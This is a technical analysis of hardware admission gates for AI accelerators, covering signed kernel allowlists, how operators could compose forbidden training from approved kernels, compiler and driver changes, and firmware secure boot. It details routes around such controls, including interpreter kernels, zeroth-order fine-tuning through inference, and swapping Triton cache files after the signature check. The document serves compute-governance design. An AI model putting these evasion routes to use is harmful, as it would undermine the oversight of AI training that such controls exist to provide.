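### Universal sets of operations

A set of operations is universal if every function with a fixed number of input and output bits can be computed by some finite sequence of those operations. Each operation in the sequence can use the original inputs and any earlier results. A single operation can be enough, such as NAND, which takes two bits and returns 0 if both are 1, and 1 otherwise. The textbook *Introduction to Theoretical Computer Science* (2019) shows how to build conditional statements and table lookup from NAND, and proves that NAND circuits can compute every function of this kind.

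Suppose an approver has signed only four kernels, each of which works through whole arrays element by element:

- Add and multiply combine two arrays.
- Compare-and-select compares two arrays and, for each element, takes its result from one of two others.
- Copy moves a block of memory somewhere else.

The host chooses the order of launches and the buffers they use, and it can fill a buffer with constants. If the numbers 0 and 1 stand for bits, NAND of a and b is 1 − ab. The host can compute this in three launches: it multiplies a by b, multiplies the result by −1 and adds 1. Add and multiply are therefore universal even without the other two kernels.

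The other kernels make programming easier. To apply the rule "if x is greater than 10, square it; otherwise add 3", the host launches a multiplication and an addition to get both answers for every x, then a compare-and-select to keep the right one, so 12 becomes 144 and 4 becomes 7. For a loop, the host repeats the same launches until the last element has finished, using compare-and-select to keep finished elements unchanged. Looking up an entry in a table is clumsier, because if the position is a computed value, the host has to compare it with every possible position in turn.

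The same applies to a whole program. A computer's state at any moment is a list of bits, and one step of the program turns this list into another. Each step therefore applies a finite function, which some fixed sequence of launches can compute. Repeating that sequence a million times runs the program for a million steps, so the operator can compose any computation with bounded memory and a bounded number of steps.

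Programmers have done this with real hardware. When most graphics hardware offered only a fixed set of drawing operations, *Interactive multi-pass programmable shading* (Peercy, Olano and colleagues, 2000) treated it as a general computer that applies one instruction to many pixels at once. The paper's compiler translated small programs into a series of drawing passes. Blending did the arithmetic, lookup tables supplied mathematical functions, a test on each pixel handled conditions, and textures served as memory. Programs in a restricted language ran on existing hardware. A fully general language needed numbers with more range and precision and the ability to use a computed value as an index, so the paper could demonstrate it only in software. The short list of operations was less of an obstacle than low precision and the lack of indexing, and AI accelerators have neither problem.

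Even hardware that only moves data can be computationally universal. *Run-DMA* (Rushanan and Checkoway, 2015) argued this for DMA engines, and *RDMA is Turing complete, we just did not know it yet!* (Reda, Canini and colleagues, 2021) showed it for ordinary network cards.

Petrie and Aarne's proposal for checking workloads includes a library of pre-defined operations from which developers would build their compute graphs. They expect the library to be fairly small because accelerators are specialised. Google's TPUs, for example, mainly support tensor operations, arithmetic and a few mathematical functions. Such a library would almost certainly be universal, so it would make workloads easier to read without restricting what they compute.

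### Data and weights that act as programs

Some kernels take instructions as data. *Look Ma, No Bubbles!* (Spector, Juravsky and colleagues, 2025) describes a "megakernel" that runs a small Llama model. Existing software divides each pass through this model into about a hundred kernels, and the GPU idles briefly between them. The megakernel is a single program that stays on the GPU and contains an interpreter. Each of the GPU's processors reads a list of instructions and carries them out in order. The host prepares these lists in advance, using seven kinds of instruction, such as one for computing attention.

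The Canadian AI company Cohere has built a complete serving system on this design. Its *Inside the megakernel serving engine for North Mini Code* (2026) describes 16 kinds of task. For each task, the host writes 128 bytes that specify the operation, the part of the result to compute and the earlier tasks to wait for. A gate that hashed kernels would find the same approved hash every time, although the work depends on a table in memory. These interpreters accept only a few large operations, mostly for language models. An interpreter that also accepted general arithmetic and comparisons would let the operator run any program under one approved hash.

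A neural network can also act as an interpreter. *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers* (Giannou, Rajput and colleagues, 2023) gives hand-constructed weights for a transformer whose input contains a program, the program's memory and a scratchpad. Each pass through the network carries out one instruction, and the output becomes the next input. The simplest version has nine layers and a single type of instruction, which subtracts one number from another and jumps to a different place in the program if the result is zero or less. This instruction is enough for a general-purpose computer. Longer programs need more passes but no more layers. A 13-layer version can train a small neural network described in its input.

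*Looped ReLU MLPs May Be All You Need as Practical Programmable Computers* (2024) proves a similar result for a simpler network, with 23 layers and no attention. Such a network alternates matrix multiplication with ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. These two operations are enough because they can compute NAND, which for bits a and b equals 1 − ReLU(a + b − 1). An approver who signed only the kernels for running a simple neural network, and let the operator choose the weights, would already have approved a universal set.

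We can infer little about ordinary language models from this result. Giannou and colleagues caution that their construction has nothing in common with how real models are trained. It is also extremely inefficient. With an input of 1,000 columns, the nine-layer network computes 18 million attention scores to perform one subtraction.

### How much slower is a composed computation?

The operator can already run any computation on the host, which the gate does not restrict. The only reason to build a forbidden computation from approved kernels on the accelerator is speed, so the list works if a computation built that way runs no faster than it would on the host.

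Spector and colleagues found that launching a kernel that does almost nothing on an H100 takes about 2.1 microseconds, or about 1.3 microseconds with CUDA graphs. A program that has to run small steps one after another, with a launch for each, could therefore run fewer than 800,000 steps per second. An ordinary processor performs billions per second, so the operator would do better to run this program on the host.

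With large arrays, one launch processes millions of elements, and memory traffic becomes the bottleneck. Adding two arrays of two-byte numbers moves six bytes per addition, because the kernel reads two numbers and writes one. Hazy Research (2025), the Stanford group that built the Llama megakernel, quotes NVIDIA's advertised H100 figures of 3,300 gigabytes of memory traffic per second and 939 trillion operations per second. At that rate, the memory can support about 550 billion additions per second, roughly 1/1,700 of the chip's peak.

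Suppose a list has no matrix multiplication kernel, and the operator builds one from element-wise multiplication and addition. A dedicated kernel would multiply two 8,192 by 8,192 matrices in about 1.2 milliseconds at peak speed. The element-wise version needs 16,384 launches of about 122 microseconds each, or two seconds in total, not counting the copies needed to line up the inputs. At that rate, ten thousand H100s would do as much matrix multiplication as about six using the dedicated kernel.

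Other computations slow down less. If a job performs 100 operations on each number, a custom kernel can read the number once and keep it on the chip until the end. A version composed of approved kernels reads and writes memory at every step, so it is up to 100 times slower.

The slowdown shrinks as the approved pieces get larger. For the small Llama model, Spector and colleagues calculate that the H100's memory could support about 1,350 passes per second. With seven kernels in each of 16 layers and an optimistic delay of 5 microseconds per kernel, the rate falls to about 770. In practice, two popular serving programs use at most half of the H100's memory bandwidth on this workload, so running the model from standard kernels takes at least twice as long as the ideal. Users of these programs already accept that slowdown.

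### When the forbidden workload is matrix multiplication

Any list that permits efficient inference has to include a matrix multiplication kernel, and training can use the same kernel for nearly all its arithmetic. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, in How To Scale Your Model, gives the usual rule of thumb of about six operations per parameter per token in training and two in inference.

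The remaining work is a small share of the arithmetic but a large share of the running time. *Data Movement Is All You Need* (2020) found that, in training one layer of BERT, matrix multiplication and closely related operations made up 99.80% of the arithmetic but only 61% of the running time. If an operator has a fast multiplication kernel but must compose everything else from small pieces, and this makes that part five times slower, training takes 0.61 + 5 × 0.39, or about 2.6 times as long. The factor of five is a guess. It could be too low for long texts, because a composed version of attention would have to write out large tables that FlashAttention avoids. But an operator determined to train a forbidden model might well accept a 2.6-fold slowdown, whereas a 1,700-fold slowdown would rule out the training.

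Fine-tuning, which adjusts a finished model, can even be done without the two extra multiplications per layer that training normally needs. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes*, Malladi, Gao and colleagues (2023) measured the model's error after nudging all the weights in a random direction, and again after nudging them in the opposite direction. The difference between the two errors gives the direction to move the weights and roughly how far. This method takes only ordinary runs of the model and no more memory than inference. On a single A100, it could fine-tune a 30-billion-parameter model, compared with 2.7 billion parameters for the standard method.

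In *Inference-Native Zeroth-Order Optimization for LLMs*, Li and Ding (2026) went further by leaving the original weights unchanged. They keep the nudges and the accumulated changes in small additional matrices of the kind used in LoRA, and send each measurement to the serving software as an inference request. With the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, a training step took only 1.16% longer than the same amount of plain inference. Training requests could share a batch with requests from ordinary users.

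A list of inference kernels would not stop this method, and neither would a rule that fixes only the model's main weights. But the method has not been shown to work for training a large model from scratch. Malladi and colleagues attribute its success partly to the model's earlier training, and Li and Ding tested learning mainly on simple text classification. The method therefore matters most for rules meant to keep an approved model unchanged.

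### Restricting composition

An approver can restrict how kernels are combined as well as which ones run. Each method has a price for legitimate users.

| Policy | Cost to legitimate users | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Approve whole graphs | New approval for each new model or layout | Chaining general-purpose graphs |
| Fix arguments and weights | New approval for each fine-tuned version | Programs in the input, if the approved weights can interpret them |
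| Cap launch rates | Slower responses for single users | Composition with large arrays |
| Cap total operations | Large users need a higher allowance | Anything small enough, including much fine-tuning |
| Exclude interpreter kernels | Loss of the fastest serving software | Composition from separate kernels |
| Log what ran | Audit work and exposure of secrets | Violations that nobody notices in time |

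Whole-job approval prevents the operator from choosing the order of kernels. But the host can copy the output of one approved graph into another, so the operator can still combine graphs into other computations. A graph that multiplies any two matrices is as general as the kernel inside it, while one that runs a complete model with fixed weights is of very little use for this, since all data has to pass through that model. An approver should therefore prefer large, specific graphs, but these also need replacing most often.

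Fixing the weights also rules out specially constructed networks like the looped transformer. An approved language model can still follow a procedure described in its prompt, but doing so takes an enormous amount of computation. By the rule of thumb above, a 7-billion-parameter model uses about 14 billion operations for every token it writes, even if the token is one digit of a sum. To block Li and Ding's method, the gate would also have to require approval for the small added matrices, which change at every training step. Companies that offer each customer a separately fine-tuned model would then need approval for every customer's version.

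Composed computations need many launches, but a strict cap on launch rates would restrict honest users first. The composed matrix multiplication makes about 8,000 launches per second, fewer than the roughly 19,000 that Qwen-2.5-7B needs to answer a single user. An operation budget is sounder because it counts the work however the operator arranges it.

A rule that excluded interpreters would slow down model serving. Cohere reports that its megakernel engine is 1.25 to 1.41 times faster overall than vLLM, a popular serving program that launches separate kernels. A company that had to give up the megakernel would therefore need roughly 25–41% more accelerators to provide the same service. The rule would also be hard to write, since any kernel with an argument that selects between operations is a small interpreter.

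A better rule might be to approve the interpreter and treat its task list as code. The gate would check the list's hash and then protect the list from changes. This would take little work where the lists stay the same, and Spector and colleagues reuse theirs for hundreds of passes. Cohere's engine is harder to check because it creates some attention and mixture-of-experts tasks on the GPU, depending on the length of users' texts and on which sub-networks the model selects. Nobody can sign those tasks in advance, so the approver would have to review the code that creates them and verify that it can produce only permitted ones.

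Logging has the same problem with megakernels. A log of launches would contain one entry for each step of the model, and each entry would cover thousands of tasks, so the log would also have to include the task lists. It would have to include copies too, because data movement alone can compute. Petrie and Aarne describe a stronger version, in which the hardware takes snapshots of the accelerator's memory at random times and stores their hashes. The developer later gives an auditor the full snapshots, with the code and data that explain how each one led to the next. This makes a composed training run harder to disguise, because the developer has to account for the numbers in memory as well as the names of the kernels.

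Such audits take a lot of skilled work and expose trade secrets. Petrie and Aarne suggest keeping the logs on site unless there is an incident, releasing them to regulators after a delay, or having a language model review them locally. These measures reduce the exposure but would not stop a forbidden job before it finished.

How well these policies work depends on the kind of cluster. A cluster that serves a few fixed models could be limited to large approved graphs with fixed weights. This would be a tolerable restriction and would leave little room to combine operations in other ways. Developers of new models need to combine operations in ways that nobody has approved yet. For them, a list of approved kernels offers little protection against forbidden training, and the approver would have to rely mainly on operation budgets and audits.

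## How would compilers and drivers have to change?

Much of the machine code that an AI accelerator runs does not exist until the program starts, so nobody can sign it in advance. Compilers on the host produce it for one model, one type of GPU and one version of the software. To work with an admission gate, developers would have to compile earlier or somewhere the operator does not control. Companies that serve finished models could probably manage this, because many already compile once and reuse the result to save time. It would be much harder for people who write and test new kernels all day.

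### From Python to machine code

PyTorch normally runs a separate kernel for each operation in a program. *Why is pytorch compile so fast?* (Turnansky, 2026) explains that this wastes time because each launch adds overhead and each kernel moves data to and from memory. `torch.compile` avoids much of this by fusing several operations into one kernel.

Many language models, for example, apply a function called SiLU to one block of numbers and multiply the result by another block. These two operations become machine code as follows:

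1. Dynamo, the first stage of `torch.compile`, traces the Python code and records its operations as a graph.
2. Inductor, a later stage, groups operations that can run together and writes a kernel for each group in Triton, a language for GPU kernels that resembles Python. AMD's *Triton kernel performance model in TraceLens* (2026) gives a typical name for such a kernel, `triton_poi_fused__unsafe_view_mul_silu_2`. "Poi" means that the kernel works element by element, the middle part lists the fused operations, and the number shows the kernel's place in the graph.
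3. Triton translates the kernel through several intermediate forms. On an NVIDIA GPU, the last two are PTX and a cubin, which is a file of finished machine code.
4. Triton stores these files in a cache on disk, and the driver loads the machine code into the GPU.

This is just-in-time (JIT) compilation, which produces a kernel's machine code while the program runs. The serving program vLLM uses `torch.compile` by default. AWS's *Accelerate model loading on Amazon EKS* says that `torch.compile` reduces the number of kernels in a transformer layer from roughly 15–30 to about 10 and raises throughput by 5–30%.

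### Why one model produces many binaries

Triton stores each compiled kernel under a hash. Red Hat's *Understanding Triton Cache* (2025) lists the hash's inputs, which include the Triton version, the kernel's source code and constants, the GPU type, and options such as the number of thread groups. If any of these changes, Triton recompiles the kernel. A gate could not rely on this hash because it is computed from the compiler's inputs, not the machine code the compiler produces, so an operator could put any code in the folder with the right name.

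Changes in data size are a common source of new binaries. Triton treats some sizes as constants. *The Anatomy of a Triton Attention Kernel* notes that Triton also compiles different versions depending on whether the distance between rows in memory is divisible by 16. PyTorch adds checks that trigger recompilation when an input's size breaks an earlier assumption. According to vLLM's *torch.compile integration*, vLLM drops these checks and by default compiles a single general version that handles all batch sizes. Operators can request additional versions for particular batch sizes, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8.

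AWS warns that a compiled file is valid only for the GPU type, model, PyTorch version and division of the model among GPUs that it was compiled for. A company that moves a model from two GPUs to four therefore needs new binaries, even if the GPUs are of the same type.

Autotuning creates still more compiled kernels. *tritonBLAS* (2025) describes how Triton compiles every candidate version of a kernel on first use and times each one on the GPU. A log in vLLM's documentation lists nine Triton candidates for one small matrix multiplication, with different block sizes and thread settings. The fastest took 0.0130 milliseconds, compared with 0.0160 for NVIDIA's standard library, and finding it took almost ten seconds of compiling and timing.

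This complicates gating in two ways. All nine candidates have to run on the accelerator, so the approver would have to sign eight kernels that nobody intends to use. The fastest kernel may also differ between machines. In vLLM's example, the runner-up was only 3% slower, so a small variation in timing could reverse the order.

Giving up autotuning would make some kernels much slower. *GPU Performance Portability needs Autotuning* (2025) reports that autotuned attention kernels ran up to 2.3 times as fast as the manufacturers' own optimised versions. But the tuning does not have to happen on the production machine. *The Anatomy of a Triton Attention Kernel* describes how IBM researchers tuned a kernel in separate test runs and turned the results into two if-else rules. Each rule selects one of two block sizes, so at most four combinations need to be compiled. Together with other improvements,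 this made the complete system about as fast as one using FlashAttention 3 on an H100. An approver could easily sign four versions of a kernel in advance.

### The driver's own compiler

A developer can also ship a kernel as PTX, which the compiler in NVIDIA's driver translates into machine code when the program runs. An approver who signed only the PTX would not have signed what the GPU receives, because the machine code that crosses the host link has a different hash. A new driver may also produce different machine code from the same PTX, and NVIDIA says the driver discards its stored translations after an upgrade.

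The driver's translation of PTX into machine code is easier to fix than `torch.compile`. A reply in *Disabling driver code cache and minimize disk activity?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, explains that the driver first looks for machine code that matches the GPU and uses PTX only if it finds none. Developers can therefore avoid the translation by including machine code for every GPU they support. NVIDIA's *PTX Compiler APIs* describes a library that does the same translation outside the driver and lets the caller control the options and keep the result. An approver could run this library on its own server and sign the output, so the driver's compiler could stay off.

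### How many kernels would need signatures?

The number of new kernels is fairly small for a single model. *Technical Report 126*, an independent test of `torch.compile` on Linux, counted between 17 and 245 new Triton kernels per model, and 916 across six models. One reason is that most layers of a model are identical. vLLM's log for a one-billion-parameter Llama model shows the model split into 17 pieces, of which only three are distinct: the piece before the first attention operation, the piece between consecutive attention operations, and the piece after the last.

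The files are also small, at about 15 megabytes for a 60-gigabyte model, according to AWS. That figure excludes ready-made libraries, which are much larger. Foundry, which Liu and colleagues built to save CUDA graphs, also saves the library code that the graphs use. For a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, the kernel binaries came to 1.4 gigabytes. The weights take up 470 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so hashing the code would add little work for a gate that already hashed the weights.

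The total grows because every combination of model, GPU type and PyTorch version needs its own set of signatures. Suppose a company serves ten models on three types of GPU and updates PyTorch four times a year. At about 150 kernels per model, the average in *Technical Report 126*, it would need 18,000 signatures a year. Nobody could review that many binaries by hand, so the approver would have to review the source code and automate the rest.

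### Compiling once and reusing the result

Developers already avoid repeated compilation because it is slow. vLLM finishes all compilation before it accepts the first request, so that users don't have to wait for it. It keeps the results in a cache folder that operators can copy to other machines. Kabakibo, Trivedi and Wang (2026), in *Breaking the Ice*, measured vLLM's start-up on an H100. With the cache off, the slowest part of compilation took 11 to 21 seconds, depending on the model, while loading cached results took 3 to 6 seconds. AWS reports a larger saving for a 640-gigabyte model, from about 80 seconds to 6.

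Some of Meta's recommendation models took far longer to compile, needing an hour or more, according to PyTorch's *The Challenge of PyTorch 2.0 Compilation*. Over about a year, Meta's engineers cut the compilation time of one of the company's largest models from around 3,000 seconds to just under 500. They removed unnecessary autotuning candidates and marked sizes that were likely to vary, so that a new size did not trigger a new compilation. A feature called MegaCache also collects the results of several compilation stages in one archive that other machines can download.

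Such an archive would be convenient to sign. The engineers also fixed a problem where one optimisation gave the same work different cache names on different runs. If two compilations of the same model do not match, an approver cannot easily confirm that a binary came from the source code it reviewed.

However, these caches exist for speed. When an entry is missing, the software compiles a new kernel and runs it, but with a gate, that kernel would need a signature before it could run.

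### Red Hat's signed Triton cache

Red Hat, a software company, has built the nearest thing to a signing process for these kernels. Its *Skip the JITters* (January 2026) describes a tool that packs a complete Triton or vLLM cache into a container image, the standard package for distributing server software. The developer can then sign the image. On a machine with two AMD GPUs, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters started in 62 seconds with the stored cache, instead of 112.

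That signature covers the package but doesn't protect the files once somebody unpacks them. Red Hat's *Protecting Triton kernel deployments with cryptographic signatures* (February 2026) therefore adds a check each time Triton looks for a kernel. Developers first run the program on a small scale so that Triton compiles everything it needs. They test the kernels, copy them to a new folder and sign the copies with a private key. Triton then takes its kernels from the signed folder. When Red Hat's engineers replaced one of the files with random bytes, the program stopped with an "Invalid signature" error.

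Developers have to sign kernels after compilation, because Triton records the location of each file in an index. Moving the files to the signed folder changes the index, which would invalidate any earlier signature. A program therefore can't compile a new kernel and sign it in one step, though a file format different from Triton's could remove this limitation.

The system is a weak defence against the operator. Triton lets outside code control only the lookup, which returns file names. Other software then opens those files and loads the kernel, so an operator could replace a file after the lookup and before it is opened. PyTorch and vLLM also keep their own caches, and Red Hat notes that its check runs only when they first call Triton and that later loads bypass it.

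Red Hat's demonstration also has a setting that lets Triton compile any kernel it cannot find in the signed folder. If an operator deleted a signed kernel, Triton would compile an unsigned replacement without showing an error message. Turning the setting off would fix this, but the operator controls both the setting and the switch that activates the whole system.

Red Hat meant its check to catch corrupted files and some attacks from outside. Its workflow of compiling, testing, copying and signing would suit a gate very well, but the check would have to move off the host and examine the machine code as it arrives at the accelerator.

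### NVIDIA's allowlist for its vision accelerator

NVIDIA already ships an allowlist for another kind of accelerator, the Programmable Vision Accelerator (PVA), which processes images in the company's chips for robots and cars. Its programs are compiled before deployment, so JIT compilation is not an issue. NVIDIA's *VPU Application Signing* explains how the list works. When a developer builds a program with NVIDIA's standard scripts, the build system writes an allowlist containing a signature for every program it has produced. An administrator installs this list. An application must register each program with the driver before running it, and the driver rejects any program whose signature is not on the list.

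Developers do almost no extra work, and the check happens once per program instead of at every launch. For a GPU, PyTorch or Triton would do the equivalent by writing a list of hashes whenever it compiled a model. The approver would review and sign the list.

The PVA's list protects a machine for its administrator, but a gate has to restrain the administrator. Since version 2007 of the driver, the check has been off by default when the system starts. An administrator can turn it on or off with one command and add programs by copying a file. Software containers can also bring their own allowlists, which take effect when the container starts, so whoever builds a container also approves its programs.

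NVIDIA's safety-certified system for cars is stricter. In production, the list is part of the system image, so changing it requires rebuilding the image and writing it to the device again. If the device accepted only images signed by someone else, the owner could not add programs. This would be close to an admission gate, although the driver would still do the checking.

### Four ways to supply signed kernels

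Developers could compile everything in advance, or the approver could sign a template that covers many versions of a kernel. A trusted compiler could also sign whatever it produces, or the gate could accept unsigned binaries that pass an automatic check. These remedies differ mainly in how much software the approver has to trust.

| Remedy | Code that the approver must trust | Delay | Loss of flexibility |
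|---|---|---|---|
| Compile everything ahead of time | Build tools at the approver, and the gate's hash check | None at run time, but each new version waits for approval | Unforeseen hardware or sizes do not work |
| Sign templates with limits | The gate's limit checks, and the review that set the limits | A very short check at each launch | Anything outside the limits needs a new approval |
| Trusted compiler that signs its output | The compiler, its rules and the computer that holds its key | Seconds to minutes for each new model | Small, if the compiler supports the developer's language |
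| Validate each binary on arrival | The validator | A fraction of a second per program | Some kernels need changes, and the check cannot judge purpose |

#### Compiling ahead of time

This is the easiest remedy to secure, because the gate only has to compare hashes. Red Hat chose not to require it because a program without a suitable stored kernel would fail, whereas JIT compilation lets it continue after a delay. With a gate, the approver wants that failure. The practical problem is predicting every combination of model, GPU and size that a customer will need.

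For combinations that nobody predicted, a reasonable fallback is to run the model without `torch.compile`, which vLLM supports. Each operation then uses its own kernel, and many of those kernels come from standard libraries that an approver could sign once for everyone. AWS reports that `torch.compile` improves throughput by 5–30%, so the fallback would reduce throughput by at most about a quarter. The vLLM setting that turns off `torch.compile` also turns off CUDA graphs, which would slow small batches further, but the two features could in principle be separated.

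#### Signing templates

The host supplies some kernel parameters as ordinary arguments at launch. For instance, vLLM's general version accepts any batch size. An approver could sign this one binary together with a permitted range of batch sizes, and the gate could quickly check each launch against that range, much as Honeycomb does.

Other parameters, such as block sizes, change the machine code, so the approver would have to compile and sign every permitted version. The nine candidates in vLLM's autotuning log use three values for each of two block sizes, along with four pipeline depths and three thread settings. Allowing every combination would require 108 binaries, which is a lot for one multiplication, but an automated process could handle them. *tritonBLAS* proposes calculating good parameters from the hardware's characteristics instead of timing every candidate, which would leave fewer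 versions to sign.

When the IBM researchers merged their specialised attention kernels into one general kernel to handle every case, performance fell by at least half. Templates therefore reduce the number of reviews more than the number of binaries.

#### A trusted compiler

The approver could let developers submit source code to a compiler that holds a signing key. If the source follows the rules, the compiler would translate it and sign the machine code without human involvement. Approving a new model would then take little longer than compiling it. The compiler could also sign all the autotuning candidates so that the developer could time them on the real accelerator.

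Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and software, already has much of the necessary process. Its *🤗 Kernels* (July 2026) describes builds that anyone can repeat to confirm that a kernel matches its public source. An automated build service signs each kernel with a short-lived key. The company's *kernels verify-signature* documents a command that checks whether an approved identity signed the kernel and whether anyone has altered the files. As of July, the software did not run this check automatically when loading a kernel. By default, it loads kernels only from publishers the community trusts, but users can override this.

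Such a signature shows where a kernel came from, but not whether it is acceptable. An approver's compiler would also have to enforce rules about the source, and a bug anywhere in it could let an operator obtain a signature for forbidden code. The compiler should therefore take its input as late in the process as possible. vLLM alone has about 280,000 lines of Python, according to Kabakibo and colleagues, and it would be better to keep all of them outside the trusted part. If the trusted part accepted Triton source, it would need only Triton and the tools that turn Triton's output into machine code. It would also have to disable some of Triton's debugging features, including one that lets a user replace the PTX with a handwritten version.

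The operator must not have access to the key, so the compiler would have to run on the approver's server or inside a protected enclosure at the data centre. A remote server is easier to secure, but developers would have to send it their unpublished kernels. Repeatable builds reduce the need to trust a single server, since the gate could require matching results from two or three compilers run by different parties.

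#### Validating binaries

A validator examines the machine code directly, so the approver does not have to trust any compiler. Honeycomb's validator took 162 milliseconds to check the 73 kernels of a small GPT training program, which is negligible compared with the time `torch.compile` takes. The validator proves where a kernel can read and write, but it does not establish what the kernel is for.

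A validator would nevertheless be a good addition to a trusted compiler. If the compiler had a bug, the validator could still reject a kernel that might overwrite other code. Compiling ahead of time is probably enough for clusters that serve a fixed set of models. Research clusters would need the trusted compiler, because their developers produce new kernels too often for each one to be approved separately.

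### What the driver would have to do differently

The driver runs on the operator's host, so the gate can't trust it. Changes to the driver are meant to make legitimate work easy for the gate to recognise. If an operator installs a different driver, the gate should reject its commands.

The driver is a better place for these changes than PyTorch or Triton. A check inside Triton misses a lot, partly because PyTorch has its own launcher for Triton kernels. Foundry works at a lower level, intercepting the calls that load code through NVIDIA's driver, so it captures kernels from Triton, NVIDIA's libraries and specialised communication software. It records a hash of each binary and the names of the kernels inside. A gated driver could send the same information to the gate before loading the code.

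#### Separate uploads for code and data

At present, code and data reach the GPU's memory by similar copy commands. The driver would need a separate command for uploading code. The gate would check each upload before placing the code in read-only memory. The driver should also upload all of a program's code when the program starts. NVIDIA's driver normally waits until a kernel's first launch to upload it, so an unapproved kernel might not cause an error until the program had been running for hours.

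Two details in Foundry show why the separation needs care. Some libraries supply a kernel in several pieces, and when the driver links them, it produces a binary that no developer signed. Foundry links the pieces in advance, and an approver could do the same before signing. Other kernels contain pointers that the software must fill in after loading. Those pointers would have to go in a separate data area, because writing them into the signed code would change its hash.

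Loading approved code this way does not have to be slow. Foundry reduced the start-up time of the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from about 650 seconds to 3.9 seconds, excluding the time to load the weights, mostly because it did not have to capture the graphs again.

#### No changes to code after approval

Once the gate has approved a kernel, neither the driver nor the kernel itself may modify it. Software that adapts kernels at run time would have to switch between several approved versions instead. vLLM already does something similar for some of its newer kernels. PyTorch's *Portable vLLM model inference kernels in Helion* describes a framework that manages tuned configurations and selects among them at run time.

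#### Approval tokens

Each launch command would carry a token identifying the approval that applies. The token could be a short number the gate issues when it accepts the code. The gate would look up the stored approval, confirm that the command points to the right code, and check the arguments against the limits. Sending the full signature with every launch would take longer and add nothing, since the gate has already verified it. For a CUDA graph, one token could cover the whole graph.

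The token does not have to be secret, because the gate compares it with the kernel being launched. An operator gains nothing by attaching one kernel's token to a launch of another.

#### Fixed command formats

The driver would have to use only a documented set of commands, and NVIDIA would have to keep that set stable or publish each change before releasing the driver. This could slow improvements. For example, a gate that could parse only the commands of CUDA 11.8 would have kept its users from getting the much faster graph launches of CUDA 13.0. A version number in each command buffer would let the gate support old and new formats together while operators upgrade.

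#### A mode for debugging and profiling

Debuggers often replace an instruction in a running program with one that stops the program. Some profilers insert extra instructions to count events. Both change the code, so the gate would block them. Profilers that only read clocks and hardware counters could continue as before.

Developers could do some of this work with approved code. AWS notes that errors are easier to trace when vLLM runs without `torch.compile`. The approver could also sign versions of common kernels with the counting instructions built in. But somebody writing a new kernel has to run it, often hundreds of times, before it is ready for approval. Hugging Face describes AI agents that now do this too. They write a kernel, build it, measure its speed and try again, and having a person approve each attempt would be too slow.

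One solution is a development mode in which the accelerator accepts unsigned kernels but runs them under tight restrictions. The gate could cap the number of operations and disable the links to other accelerators. It would also have to erase the accelerator's memory whenever the mode changed, so that nobody could load an approved model in normal mode and then modify it with unsigned code. An operator might still run small forbidden jobs on many such accelerators at once, so the approver would have to limit how many could be in development mode at the same time. The cap on operations would have to be low enough that operators still preferred normal mode for ordinary work, but high enough that developers could time a realistic kernel. That should be possible, since most kernels finish in well under a second.

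## How is accelerator firmware checked, and what would a gate add?

An accelerator runs any kernel its host sends, but it runs firmware only with a valid signature. Usually only the manufacturer holds the signing key, so the operator can't install its own firmware. However, the operator can often choose among the manufacturer's versions and change many settings. A gate could restrict the operator to versions and settings that an approver has accepted. It would have to rely partly on the accelerator's own reports, because some firmware never crosses the host link.

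### How an NVIDIA GPU starts

NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs, which include the H100 and B300, start from code in read-only memory (ROM) that nobody can change after manufacture. The Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* describes the sequence:

1. When the power comes on, a dedicated security processor in the GPU runs the ROM code and completes its own secure boot. The host plays no part in this.
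2. The driver waits for the security processor to finish, then sends it a message. The message gives the address of a small loader program in host memory, together with the loader's hash, a signature and a public key.
3. The security processor checks the signature and starts the loader.
4. The loader checks and starts the firmware of the GPU System Processor (GSP), which communicates with the driver.

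A signature that arrives with its own public key proves nothing by itself, because an attacker could supply both. The chip also has to compare the key with something it already holds. This is usually a hash of the accepted key, stored in fuses, which are elements on the chip that the manufacturer can set only once.

The GSP firmware comes from the host. According to NVIDIA's *GSP Firmware*, the files are part of the driver package and are stored in a folder on the host's disk. A gate could therefore hash this firmware as it crosses the link at each start and refuse any version not on its list. The list would be short, since one file can serve a generation of GPUs. But the security processor finishes starting before the driver loads, so the gate would have to rely on the GPU to identify that processor's firmware.

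The older Ampere generation, which includes the A100, has a longer chain. The Linux kernel documentation's *Falcon (FAst Logic Controller)* explains that the host loads a highly privileged program onto one of the GPU's small processors, where the hardware checks its signature. That program then verifies and starts the GSP firmware, which the host can't load directly. Other signed code, from a ROM on the graphics card, starts further processors before the driver loads. A gate for mixed GPU generations would need to recognise each of these sequences.

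Petrie and Aarne point out that each accelerator has components from several manufacturers, and that these components can have their own firmware. One board may therefore have several signing keys. An approver would need the relevant manufacturer's help to add new firmware features, but not to block existing versions with a gate.

### Caliptra, an open root of trust

Caliptra is an open design for a root of trust, the part of a chip that performs these checks and provides evidence of the result. Microsoft, Google, NVIDIA and AMD develop it with the CHIPS Alliance, an industry group for open hardware. Anyone can inspect the circuit design and firmware, which matters for a gate because rival states or companies might not trust a secret design. CHIPS Alliance (2025) announced the current version, 2.1, in October 2025.

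CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, the specification, requires the ROM to check several things before it runs Caliptra's firmware:

- The manufacturer's public key must match a hash in the fuses, and the fuses must not mark it as revoked.
- The manufacturer's signature must be valid.
- The owner's signature must also be valid.
- Each part of the firmware must match its hash in the signed header.
- The security version number must not be lower than a counter in the fuses.

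The Open Compute Project (OCP), an industry group that publishes designs for data-centre hardware, has secure-boot guidelines, and Caliptra is meant to fit into OCP's wider security requirements. The basic idea is that the manufacturer vouches for the firmware and the device's owner decides which updates to install.

An approver could use the owner's signature to block unapproved firmware. In a normal data centre, the owner is the company that runs the machines. If the fuses contain a hash of the owner's key, Caliptra refuses firmware without that owner's signature. A treaty or regulation could require the factory to store a hash of the approver's key there instead. If the fuses are empty, Caliptra accepts whatever owner key comes with the firmware and only reports which key it was.

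How much protection Caliptra gives depends on how the chip uses it. In passive mode, Caliptra controls only its own firmware and records what the rest of the chip loads. An approver would want subsystem mode, introduced with version 2, in which Caliptra also authorises the rest of the chip's firmware before it runs.

The fuse counter protects against rollback. After fixing a serious flaw, the manufacturer can raise the firmware's security version number and the counter to block all older versions. CHIPS Alliance requires each counter to reach at least 64 and expects manufacturers to use it sparingly. An approver who used one step a month could exhaust a 64-step counter in a little over five years. For routine changes, it would be better to keep the list of acceptable versions in the gate.

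#### The identity chain

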